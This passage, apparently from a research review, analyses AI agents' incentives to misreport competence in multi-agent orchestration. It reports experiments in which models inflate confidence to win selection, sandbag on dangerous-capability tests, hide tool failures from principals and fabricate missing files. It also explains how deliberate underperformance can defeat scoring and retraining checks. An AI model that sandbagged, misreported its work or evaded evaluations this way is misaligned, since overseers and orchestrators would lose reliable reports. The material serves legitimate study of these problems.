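With η = 1 and d = 0.1, the penalty for the lie is 0.01. Selection was worth 1 in the web-retrieval experiments, so an agent that needed an extra 0.1 to win a place would have a net gain of 0.99. The platform would have to raise η above 100 to deter it, and above 10,000 to deter an agent that needed only an extra 0.01. No finite η deters every agent, because an agent can be arbitrarily close to the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues call this threshold manipulation.

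When b and η both equal 1, an agent gains by crossing the cutoff if the exaggeration required is smaller than 1. An agent that calculated its payoffs would therefore have crossed in practically every case. Only 51.6% crossed, perhaps because many models didn't work out the payoffs, or because the mention of a score for accuracy made them more careful. In a separate trial, the researchers gave agents a tool that calculated the payoff from each possible report, and 75.3% crossed under the same scoring rule.

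An agent with accurate beliefs about its own ability can still gain by misreporting them. DeepSeek's initial beliefs were much more accurate than those of the Qwen models, but in the simulation its most profitable reports were on average 0.67 away from its beliefs, compared with about 0.2 for Qwen. One likely reason is that an agent that correctly gives itself a low chance must inflate its report more to reach the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues caution against concluding that DeepSeek is more strategic by nature.

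Having the agents revise their beliefs together reduced the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the retrieved documents fell because the revised beliefs were less useful for ranking the agents. Strategic reporting reduced quality further.

The same arithmetic applies when a single agent has to meet a fixed threshold, for example to act without human approval. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 32 answers from a small Qwen model for each of 100 questions. They calculated the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it assigned to the words. A program then kept the answer with the best combination of Brier score and a bonus for meeting the threshold.

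On questions where the model's real success rate was below the bar of 0.7, the chosen answer's confidence fell between 0.7 and 0.8 in 65.8% of cases, compared with 18.6% when the program had only one answer to choose from. The model had no information about the bar, so the exaggeration came entirely from the selection program. Training that rewards a model for clearing a bar could plausibly have the same effect, without the model deciding to lie.

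Because this kind of exaggeration is predictable, a principal can raise its bar to offset it and screen agents exactly as if they were honest, according to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026). Suppose clearing the bar is worth 0.04 and η is 1, so that agents will exaggerate by up to 0.2. A principal that wants to approve agents whose true chance is at least 70% can set the bar at 90%. This works only if the gain from approval is small. If approval were worth 1, almost every agent would gain by claiming 100%, and no bar could separate them.

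### Removing the gain from selection

The platform can also remove the gain from lying instead of increasing the penalty for it. Compensated proper scoring, which Zhou and colleagues base on Boutilier's work, charges each selected agent exactly what selection is worth to it. The score is then the agent's only incentive, so honest reporting is again its best strategy.

Audited pivot scoring, the mechanism the paper proposes, keeps that charge and the score and adds two more payments. A selected agent pays for displacing others, as in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, and receives a credit if an audit finds its proposal relevant.

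Suppose three agents compete for two places. A believes its proposal has an 80% chance of being relevant, B 60% and C 50%. Selection is worth 1 to each agent, and a relevant proposal in either place earns a credit of 1. The score is one minus the squared error, so higher is better, and it has a weight of 1. If C claims 70%, it takes B's place.

| What C is paid for | C's expected payoff if it reports 50% | If it claims 70% |
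|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 0 | 1.00 |
| Selection and score | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Under compensated proper scoring, C's lie lowers its score by 0.04. Audited pivot scoring also deducts 0.6 for displacing B and adds an expected credit of only 0.5, so C loses another 0.1. If C's chance really were 70%, the expected credit would exceed the deduction, and C would gain from taking the place.

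Zhou and colleagues tested both remedies on the 200 queries, using the tool that listed the payoff from each permitted report. The tool didn't mark the best option, and the model made the final choice.

| Result | Score without compensation | Compensated proper scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from first belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Eligible agents crossing the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
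| Queries with the same selection as under honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

Both remedies removed nearly all of the exaggeration. The simpler one kept reports closer to the agents' beliefs and reproduced the honest selection 7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5). The other, audited pivot scoring, had a slightly better Brier score and fewer agents crossing the cutoff. Models chose the report with the highest payoff 94% of the time under the simpler rule and 87% under audited pivot scoring. It isn't clear why these rates differed, since both rules only required models to find the largest number in a list.

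The trial shows that models can follow incentives that a tool has worked out for them. We don't know whether they would respond as well to a written description of either rule, because the researchers tested the rules only with the tool. An orchestrator using either rule would probably have to supply a payoff calculator too.

The case for the more complicated rule, audited pivot scoring, comes from simulations in which software agents chose their reports but sometimes misjudged the payoffs. With moderate errors, agents changed the selection in 11.2% of cases under this rule and 18.6% under compensated proper scoring. A lie that changes the selection lowers the agent's payoff by about twice as much under audited pivot scoring, so it takes a bigger error to make the lie look profitable. Giving the score in compensated proper scoring about eight times as much weight closed most of the gap, but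 it would also make the variance that audits add to the score payments 64 times as large.

Software also chose the reports in the second task, which was to diagnose 50 faults in PostgreSQL databases. Six specialist agents ran their own checks and exchanged findings, and the orchestrator passed on the conclusions of two of them. The selected pair met the benchmark's standard for success on 62.7% of faults under an uncompensated score and 90.7% under audited pivot scoring. Since no language model chose its own report at that stage, the experiment measured how much honest reports would help but did not test whether models would give them.

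### Rare audits and wrong charges

Both remedies depend on checking whether proposals were relevant, which takes too many resources to do every time. The platform can instead audit each proposal with a fixed probability and divide the resulting payment by that probability. C's honest report earns an average score of 0.75. If the platform audits 30% of proposals, C gets nothing 70% of the time and an average of 2.50 otherwise, so its average payment is still 0.75. With a 10% audit rate, the average payment after an audit is 7.50.

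C's best report is therefore the same at any audit rate, provided that C maximizes only its average payoff. But lower audit rates make its income much less steady. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the audit rate from 100% to 10%, the variance of payments rose 15-fold in web retrieval and 30-fold in database diagnosis. At the 10% rate, the platform audited none of the six agents in just over half of the rounds.

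Under audited pivot scoring, agents also owe the charge for displacing others whether or not they are audited. In the example with three agents, B reports honestly, wins a place, and owes 0.5 for keeping C out. With a 10% audit rate, B receives nothing to offset that charge nine times out of ten. Someone has to cover those losses, a weakness the rule shares with other contracts that rely on fines.

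The platform must audit the losers' proposals as well as the winners'. This is feasible in web retrieval, where every agent produces its documents before stating its confidence. If agents forecast their success before doing any work, auditing a loser would require it to do a job that the orchestrator had given to another agent.

The charge for selection also has to be accurate. In the simulations, when the platform misjudged the value of selection by 5%, the share of queries with the honest selection fell from 100% to about 15% under compensated proper scoring and to 46.5% under audited pivot scoring. If selection is worth 1.05 and the charge is 1, agents gain 0.05 from being selected. Under compensated proper scoring, that makes lying worthwhile for any agent within about 0.22 of the cutoff, since 0.22² is roughly 0.05. With the place values used in the experiment, the displacement charge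 narrows this range to about 0.07.

A platform can know how much an agent gains from being selected if the platform provides the benefit, for example as a quota of future queries, but it can't easily know what the agent's operator gains elsewhere, such as publicity, data or a returning customer. Zhou and colleagues exclude these outside benefits from their guarantees, along with collusion between agents, and leave open whether the platform can afford the payments. The guarantees therefore don't cover an agent whose operator earns money from every job, unless the platform can measure and charge for that income.

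### Other experiments with stakes

The clearest support comes from *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), which told a model whether its chance of success on a task was 15% or 85%, so the model didn't have to estimate its own ability. The model then reported one of these figures to a simulated user, who could pay it to do the task or do the work herself. The model earned its fee even if it failed, but the user might then not trust it in a second round.

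Even when told that its chance of success was 15%, the model claimed 85% on 56% of tasks. However, the prompt called the model a "strategic" agent and told it to maximise its payoff, which comes close to inviting it to lie. Across five versions of the prompt, the rate ranged from 56% to 86%, and it was lowest when the prompt asked the model to work out its payoffs in both rounds before choosing. The model tended to underestimate how likely the user was to hire it, so it exaggerated less than would have been profitable.

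Arghal and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, real mathematics questions without telling it its chances. Its average confidence was 9.6 points above its accuracy when they only asked for it, and 19.2 points above when the report could win a fee. Its reports also became less informative, which an orchestrator can't correct afterwards. Its average confidence was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when no fee was at stake, but only 13.9 points higher when one was.

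Models also exaggerate without a payoff formula or a prompt that calls them strategic. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents wrote descriptions of software tools, and buyer agents chose tools from the descriptions alone. Each seller could see a real example of its tool's output, and its only instruction was to get the tool selected more often. Sellers added output fields that their tools didn't provide and copied wording from the most popular competitors. That instruction is closer to what an operator might give a real agent, and the result suggests that the pressure to be selected can inflate published skill descriptions as well as confidence scores.

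Two experiments found little or no exaggeration, but neither gave models much opportunity to gain from it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, against 1 point for a right answer. The models' stated confidence hardly changed. It had no reason to change, because a larger penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, and stating higher confidence gained the model nothing. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models almost never declined.

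In the other experiment, from *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), models worked under a prompt that tied their bonus and continued employment to demonstrating success. After finishing the work, they stated whether they had succeeded, and they falsely claimed success on at most 1.7% of tasks in any condition. But the tasks were mostly easy. In the condition with the 1.7% rate, the model failed only 8 of 60 tasks and falsely claimed success on one of them, and eight failures are too few to show how often it would lie about failing.

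Stakes can make reports more useful when agents are rewarded only for accuracy. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet an imaginary currency on their own answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those backed by tiny bets were much less reliable. An orchestrator could rely on such bets as long as a large bet doesn't also improve the agent's chance of being chosen.

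Models can also respond differently to the same rule. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compared two Llama models in an auction designed to make honest bidding the best policy. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid matched its true valuation in all 30 runs, while Llama 3.1 8B's was usually close but matched exactly only once. The better bidder won every time with either model, so these small errors did not change who was selected. They could do so near a cutoff, so an orchestrator would have to test a payment rule on the specific models that will bid under it.

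## Why an agent might understate its competence, and whether models do

In the experiments with stakes, a higher report won a place or a fee. A low report can also benefit an agent, if the orchestrator uses what it learns about the agent to set harder terms for the next job. Factory workers have limited their output for the same reason. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes an employee of a large tyre plant, whose account comes from a 1931 study. When pieceworkers at the plant raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company immediately cut the rate, and after that they treated $7 as the maximum. The employee said they could have done much more, "but we are careful not to".

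### The ratchet effect

Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analysed it in planned economies, where planners used a factory's current output to help set its future targets. A manager had to weigh the reward for a good year against the tougher targets that would follow.

Suppose a job costs a skilled agent 40 and an ordinary agent 60. The buyer can't observe these costs. It pays 60 if it thinks the agent is ordinary and 40 once it knows the agent is skilled. A skilled agent that passes for ordinary in two rounds makes a profit of 20 in each, or 40 in all. If the buyer finds out after the first round, the agent makes 20 in that round and nothing in the next.

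To get skilled agents to reveal their skill, the buyer might offer 80 in the first round to any agent that admits to a cost of 40, and then pay that agent 40 in the second. A skilled agent would earn 40 in total, as much as it would by hiding its skill, so it would have no reason to understate. But the offer would give ordinary agents a reason to overstate, because one could claim to be skilled, earn 20 in the first round and turn down the second.

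Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study a planner that deals over two periods with a firm of either high or low productivity. An unproductive firm makes no profit. A productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is more likely to be unproductive, so it would like to keep the planner uncertain. The planner can sometimes get the firm to reveal its productivity, but typically has to pay more per unit of output in the first period than it would if they dealt only once.

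The problem gets worse when there are many possible levels of ability. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) proves that when ability can fall anywhere in a range, no first-period payment rule gets every agent to reveal its own level, because an agent loses almost nothing by a small pretence. Suppose the agent keeps every unit of cost it saves, and its effort costs it half the square of the effort, so that the best level of effort is 1. If it slacks just enough to look 0.1 more expensive than it is, it loses 0.005 in the first period. It then gains 0.095 in the second because the buyer expects less of it.

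The buyer can't promise to ignore what it learns about an agent. Laffont and Tirole show that if it could, it would do best to offer the same terms twice, and agents would have no reason to hide their skill. In the example with costs of 40 and 60, a guaranteed price of 60 in both rounds costs the buyer no more than it pays when skilled agents hide, and skilled agents lose nothing by identifying themselves. An orchestrator could make such a promise in software by fixing an agent's terms for its next hundred jobs. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities can't, because it runs the test to decide how to treat the model afterwards.

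Competition also weakens the ratchet effect. Charness and colleagues had people play workers and firms in a laboratory. A worker produced either 50 or 100 units, and the firm charged a fee that it could raise in the second stage if the worker looked talented. By the paper's figures, a talented worker who produces 100 earns 25 in the first stage, but the firm can then raise the fee enough to leave the worker nothing in the second. A talented worker who produces 50 earns only 12.50 in the first stage, but keeps the lower fee and earns 25 in the second. If the stages are equally long, the worker earns 37.50 in total by hiding talent, compared with 25 by revealing it.

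Many talented workers hid their ability when workers and firms had to stay together. Hiding almost disappeared when they could change partners, whether there were spare firms or spare workers. A talented worker could leave a firm that raised its fee if other firms were available. When there were spare workers, the firm might hire someone else for the second stage anyway, so a worker had less to gain from hiding to protect their later terms.

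People don't always see the advantage of hiding their ability. Charness and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri in which most participants revealed their ability even when this hurt them, and employers often failed to exploit it. In a 1999 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, with students and Chinese managers, the ratchet effect appeared, but the players took time to learn it. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret because, as Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) show in *The Ratchet Effect*, the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists.

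### What an AI agent could gain

An AI agent that looks less able may get easier tasks, a larger budget, a lower target or fewer restrictions. If the orchestrator sends the hardest bugs to the agent with the best record, that agent will fail more often, which will hurt its record. An agent that could fix a bug with 30,000 tokens but asks for 60,000 has more room for mistakes, and an operator that bills by the token earns twice as much if the agent uses them all. An orchestrator that raises the required pass rate after every good month gives its agents the same reason to hold back as Weitzman's factory managers. A model that proves skilled at something dangerous may face retraining, closer monitoring or a delayed release.

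Most of these gains go to the operator, which takes part in later rounds and can tell the model to work slowly or publish a modest skill description. A model that keeps no memory between jobs has no later rounds to consider, unless its prompt or training gives it a reason to act as if it did.

Whether an agent does better to look strong or weak depends on how it gets its next job. Laffont and Tirole contrast their agent, who may try to prove that he is inefficient, with the agent in a model by Holmström, who tries to prove that he is efficient because a competitive market bases his pay on past performance. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that sells its services to many orchestrators has more reason to overstate its competence, while an agent inside one company that will get work whatever it reports has more reason to understate it. An agent could also do both, by exaggerating its chance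 of success to win a job and its expected cost to get a bigger budget.

A Vickrey auction gives skilled agents some protection. If an agent with a cost of 40 competes against one with a cost of 60, and both bid their true costs, the first agent is paid 60 each time because the price depends on the rival's bid. But the buyer may use the winning bid of 40 to set a maximum price of 45 for the next auction. The agent would then have done better to bid just under 60 the first time.

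### Low forecasts and deliberate failure

An agent that gives a low forecast and then does its best leaves evidence of the understatement. Suppose it states a 60% chance of success on each of 50 jobs and succeeds at 45. An agent whose real chance was 60% would do that well in fewer than one in 100,000 sets of 50 jobs, so the orchestrator can tell that the forecasts were too low. GPT-5.2 left this kind of evidence in *MarketBench*, where it succeeded more often than it forecast. The model had no job to avoid, which suggests that it underestimated itself by mistake.

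An agent can hide that it understates its competence by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Suppose it can complete 90% of its jobs but forecasts a 60% success rate. If it deliberately fails a third of the jobs it could have done, its success rate drops to 60% and matches its forecasts. An orchestrator that corrects forecasts using past results, as Agora does, will then have no discrepancy to correct.

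Scoring the agent's forecasts can even encourage sandbagging. An honest agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always says so has a Brier score of 0.09. A sandbagger that decides in advance which third of the jobs to fail can forecast 0% for those and 90% for the rest. It scores 0 on the first group and 0.09 on the second, for an average of 0.06, so it looks like the better forecaster. An agent that forecast 0% every time and failed on purpose would have a perfect score of 0. Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecaster can't influence the outcome. The principal therefore also has to reward success, as SingleTask does.

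*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) connects this behaviour to two standard ideas in economics. Moral hazard arises when a principal can't observe what an agent does after taking on a task, such as how hard it tries. Adverse selection arises when the principal can't observe what kind of agent it is dealing with. The paper applies both to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its principal's. It treats an agent that secretly works against the principal now as a case of moral hazard, and one that shapes the principal's beliefs to gain trust or autonomy for later as a case of adverse selection.

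Sandbagging combines hidden actions and hidden types, because the agent uses low effort to give a false impression of its ability. Laffont and Tirole's model includes both. The buyer observes only a firm's final cost, which is its natural cost minus whatever its effort saves, so a skilled firm that makes little effort looks the same as an ordinary firm that works hard. Rauba and colleagues recommend monitoring and outcome-based feedback for hidden actions, and better screening for hidden types. Neither is enough against sandbagging, because an agent can fail a screening test on purpose, and rewards for success may not outweigh what it expects to gain from easier terms later.

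Rauba and colleagues also address the objection that language models aren't rational actors of the kind economists assume. They reply that the assumption is more natural for models than for people, because developers train models to optimise objectives. This is a weak reason to expect models to understate their ability, since training usually rewards success, and models often missed the most profitable report in the payoff experiments.

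### Experiments with models that hold back

The best-known early experiments showed that models could underperform when they were instructed to or given a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews two of them. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) told a model to answer questions wrongly if the right answer might reveal dangerous information. It did, although it answered the same questions correctly under ordinary instructions. Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

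The experiment by Meinke and colleagues is closer to the ratchet effect. The model learned that high scores would have a consequence and had to infer that it should score lower, though the prompt supplied both the goal and the threat to that goal.

Later work suggests that some models underperform more readily than others. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform on multiple-choice questions, and two largely ignored the instruction. They may have resisted it or failed to understand what it required. Larger models may well behave differently, but an evaluator can't assume that a model will underperform when told to.

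How firmly a model believes that a high score will bring a penalty also affects whether it underperforms on purpose. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, deliberately failed 43% of the questions on a supposed test of dangerous abilities before it was trained on documents describing such a penalty, and 96% afterward. The prompt had already told the model to hold back on such tests, so the training seems to have made the threat more credible without supplying a new goal. When the same kind of questions came without the warning, the model never underperformed on purpose.

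Haroen and colleagues used a prompted model because they couldn't find one that hid its behaviour without prompting. They put 13 open-weight models in situations where misbehaviour could avert a threat, such as decommissioning. None showed signs of behaving well only because it suspected it was being watched. Most either refused, out of honesty, to misbehave or misbehaved while acknowledging the test. This search covered a related kind of deception, so it doesn't rule out spontaneous sandbagging, but it provides no evidence of it either.

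An evaluator faces the same risk wherever the tendency to understate competence comes from. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a team of testers couldn't reliably identify those models.

### Recovering hidden ability

A developer that can't tell whether a model is holding back can still try to train it to do its best, but the people or models checking its answers may be less able than it is. Ryd and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when the prompt called for it. Another team tried to restore its performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems.

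The second team had ten verified answers and two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B. It could train the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and could reward it for answers that a supervisor judged to be good (reinforcement learning).

| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85% to 94% |
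| Imitating Llama 3.1 8B's answers, in mathematics | 40% |
| Imitating ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, in mathematics | Almost nothing |
| Imitating a supervisor, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99% |

Reinforcement learning failed on its own because the model learned to give wrong answers that convinced the weaker supervisor. Rewarding it only for matching the ten verified answers didn't help, because it hardly ever gave a correct answer to reinforce. Imitation training first got the model to give some correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward. The combined method worked even with Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor.

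These results depend on the model being unable to tell training from real use. A model that can may answer correctly during training and hold back again afterwards. When Ryd and colleagues gave their model clues about whether it was in training or real use, the share recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The condition may become harder to meet because newer models are better at recognising tests.

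The success with ten verified answers is encouraging, since a developer could check that many even for difficult work. But the tasks were short, and a long programming job offers many more opportunities to pass off a deliberate failure as an honest one. The researchers had also trained the sandbagging into the model, so it may have been easier to remove than sandbagging that developed during ordinary training. An orchestrator that hires an outside agent can't use the method, because retraining requires access to the model.

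### Are the models just following instructions?

Summerfield and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace was enthusiastic at first, but after studying recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers may similarly be prompting models to scheme.

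They argue that the sandbagging experiment by van der Weij and colleagues doesn't rule out the mundane explanation that models tend to follow instructions. They suspect that when a prompt gives a model conflicting goals, much of the concern comes from the alarming story. If a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert but also mentions that another is better, and the model wavers between the two, nobody will conclude that it threatens humanity. Yet they consider this formally equivalent to the findings of many scheming papers. They ask for control conditions that can separate such explanations.

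The objection also applies to the later experiments. Cacioli told his models to underperform, Haroen and colleagues' prompt told Kimi to hold back on dangerous tests, and Ryd and colleagues trained their model to give wrong answers. Haroen and colleagues also gave Kimi ordinary questions as a control, and it answered those as well as it could. This shows that the supposed danger of the test triggered the underperformance, but not that Kimi would have held back without the prompt.

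One possible reply is that a model can follow instructions and scheme at the same time, if someone instructs it to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues answer that such a model is much less worrying than one that forms harmful goals of its own, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is less reassuring when one company's orchestrator hires another company's agent, because the agent's operator can tell an obedient model to appear slow or weak, which harms the orchestrator's company. Experiments with instructed models therefore provide some evidence about the danger from dishonest operators, even if they reveal little about the models' own tendencies.

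Another reply is that models sometimes write in their reasoning that they intend to underperform. Summerfield and colleagues find this suggestive but warn that the written steps may only partly reflect how a model reaches its answer. Some researchers would accept weaker evidence because the consequences of scheming could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reject this argument, though they agree that rapid progress sometimes justifies publishing preliminary results. They want separate tests of whether models can scheme and whether they tend to, because a more capable model won't necessarily be more inclined to scheme.

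A limited search found no experiment that directly tested whether an agent would understate its ability to an orchestrator to avoid work. Researchers could adapt Zhou and colleagues' design, which held a model's proposal fixed and varied only what it stood to gain from its report. They could record a model's confidence on a set of tasks, tell it that the least confident agents would get a lighter workload, and ask again. Repeating the question without mentioning workload would show how much the answers vary anyway. Having the model do the tasks in both conditions would show whether it only reported lower confidence or also performed worse.

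If a prompt describes the reward for a low number, an agent might take it as a request for one. Zhou and colleagues' experiment had the same problem with high numbers. A more demanding test would leave the reward out of the prompt and run for several rounds, giving harder tasks to the agents that had reported the most confidence. The agents would have to discover the ratchet for themselves, as the pieceworkers at the tyre plant did.

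## Checking claims against performance

An orchestrator that delegates work to another company's agent usually starts with the agent's card. Under version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a card can have 14 fields. Eight are required: the agent's name, description, version number, skills, technical capabilities, network connections, and the formats it accepts and returns. "Capabilities" means features such as streaming output, not how well the agent works. The card has no field for the underlying model or for test results.

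A provider may also sign its card digitally. A valid signature shows that the card came from that provider and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the agent can do what the card claims. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, note that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims. The signature does stop a provider from blaming a forger when a claim turns out to be false.

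Agent directories also check the format of an agent's card rather than the agent's ability. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, Google's Agent Registry compares each uploaded card with the A2A specification before listing it, and uses the skills text for keyword search. A developer could therefore list a skill the agent lacks, and the card would still pass the check and appear in more searches. Exaggerated descriptions can then influence which agent an orchestrator chooses.

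A provider could add success rates to its agent's card through the protocol's extension field. The orchestrator would still need to know who ran the tests, on which tasks and with which version of the agent. To be sure of the rates, it has to grade some of the agent's work itself.

### How many graded tasks a claim needs

Suppose a provider claims that its agent completes 90% of jobs of a certain kind. An orchestrator could grade the agent on 20 such jobs and reject the claim if it completes 15 or fewer. This rule would wrongly reject the claim about 4% of the time if the agent's true success rate is 90%, and correctly reject it about 76% of the time if the true rate is 70%.

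A common standard is to reject a true claim no more than 5% of the time and catch a false one at least 80% of the time. The number of tasks this takes is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

where p is the claimed success rate and q is the lower rate that the test should catch. For a claim of 90%, the orchestrator needs about 20 tasks to catch an agent at 70%, about 70 to catch one at 80%, and about 250 to catch one at 85%. The number rises quickly because the gap between the two rates is squared in the formula.

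Comparing two agents takes more tasks than checking one, because chance affects both scores. Distinguishing an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks from one that succeeds on 85% takes about 540 tasks per agent if they work on separate sets. Giving both agents the same tasks usually reduces that number, because neither can score higher just by getting an easier set.

Finding a small difference isn't always worth the cost. If a successful job is worth $100, an agent whose success rate is five percentage points lower than claimed costs the principal $5 per job on average. At $10 to run and grade each task, a 250-task test costs $2,500. The principal recovers that only after 500 jobs, and only if the test reveals the shortfall and a true 90% agent is available at the same price. The orchestrator would also need a separate test for each kind of work.

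When an orchestrator tests many agents briefly, the highest score tends to overstate the top scorer's true success rate. If ten agents all have a true success rate of 80% and each attempts 20 tasks, the highest score among them will average about 93%. An orchestrator that selects the top scorer should expect it to do worse on later tasks, or test it again on new tasks before relying on the figure.

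### Why a track record can mislead

Gathering evidence from ordinary jobs takes less extra work than testing, because the principal needs those jobs done anyway. But the orchestrator sees results only for the agents it chooses. Suppose its usual agent has succeeded on 80% of jobs, and it tries a new agent whose true success rate is 90%. The new agent has a 10% chance of failing its first job. If it fails, its record is 0%, and an orchestrator that always picks the agent with the best record will never choose it again. An overrated agent keeps getting jobs until its failures lower its record, but underrating persists because the agent gets no more jobs.

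The orchestrator can avoid this by giving some jobs to agents at random. If it sets aside 5% of 1,000 jobs for five other agents, each gets ten. If those agents succeed 70% of the time and the usual agent 90%, this causes ten extra failures. Ten results per agent is still only half the number needed to tell a 90% agent from a 70% one.

The mix of tasks an agent is given can also distort its record. Suppose agent A fixes 95% of easy bugs and 60% of hard ones, while agent B fixes 90% and 50%. If the orchestrator sends A four hard bugs for every easy one, A's overall success rate is 67%. If B gets the opposite mix, its success rate is 82%. B looks much better than A, although it is worse at both kinds of bug. Separate records for easy and hard bugs would solve this, but each would contain fewer results.

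An agent's track record is less useful for predicting its performance on jobs unlike those it has done before, and the record may be out of date if the agent has since changed. GPT-5.2's results in *MarketBench* depended heavily on its scaffold, so an agent's performance can change a lot even when its model stays the same. An outside orchestrator may not notice such a change, because the provider assigns the version number on the agent's card. The orchestrator could run the same 20 tasks every month, but that would reveal only a large drop in performance.

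Grading errors make good and bad agents look more alike. If a grader passes 30% of bad work and rejects 5% of good work, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks will appear to succeed on 88.5%, and one that succeeds on 70% will appear to succeed on 75.5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, and the number of tasks needed to detect it rises from about 20 to about 47. More grading can't help if the grader consistently passes a certain kind of mistake, because an agent prone to that mistake will keep its good record.

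Tomašev and colleagues argue that the difficulty of checking a result should affect who gets the task. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code can be checked automatically, so an orchestrator can hand them to an agent it doesn't trust. Open-ended research calls for either a trusted agent or intensive supervision. Trust therefore matters most for the tasks where an orchestrator has the fewest reliable assessments of an agent's work.

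Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a test score may not predict performance on real work. An agent could deliberately underperform, or its operator could use a more expensive model whenever a request looks like a test. The orchestrator can avoid both problems by grading a random sample of real jobs after delivery, provided that nothing in the requests reveals which jobs it will grade.

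### Agents' accounts of finished work

The simplest way to keep a performance record would be to ask each agent whether it finished the job. The A2A protocol makes this easy because the remote agent sets the status of its own task, including the status for work that "has finished successfully", and decides which messages to keep in the task's history.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents admit failure. It gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as asked. In some, the file-reading tool didn't work. In others, a document lacked the answer or a file didn't exist. GPT-5 judged the final responses, counting an agent as honest if it disclosed the problem or the real source of its answer.

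| Obstacle | Average share of responses that hid it | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file reader | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File without the needed information | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| Unreadable file next to a similar readable one | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
| No download tool | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
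| Requested file not on the web | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

When the requested file didn't exist, agents created a fake one without disclosing it in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never hid the missing file, but it hid the broken file reader 62.5% of the time, so a model that discloses one kind of failure may still conceal another.

Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but they also offer more innocent explanations. Training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and a brief error message from a tool may have little influence on what the model does next. The models tested were from 2025, so current rates may differ. The rates also cover only failures with a clear external cause, so they are compatible with the low rate of false claims in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, where models rarely failed.

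Concealment on this scale could reverse the ranking of two agents. If an agent completes 90% of its jobs and hides 27.5% of its failures, it reports success on about 93% of jobs. An agent that completes 70% and hides 97.5% of its failures reports success on about 99%. An orchestrator that relied on these reports would choose the worse agent, and further reports would make it more confident in that choice.

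Instructions reduce concealment but do not eliminate it. When Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess or simulate results and to report anything unusual, concealment fell from 64% to 25% in one model, from 78% to 30% in another and from 83% to 50% in the third. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, also lowered the rates by 22 to 40 percentage points. An orchestrator that needs answers in a fixed format could at least include an option for reporting failure.

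Tests of the finished work, or logs that the agent can't edit, provide a more reliable record. In several of the runs that Guo and colleagues describe, the log showed a search finding nothing just before the agent gave a confident answer. An orchestrator that runs the tools itself can check for such contradictions automatically. If another company runs the agent and hides its intermediate steps, the orchestrator can examine only what the agent delivers.

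### Correcting reports with past results

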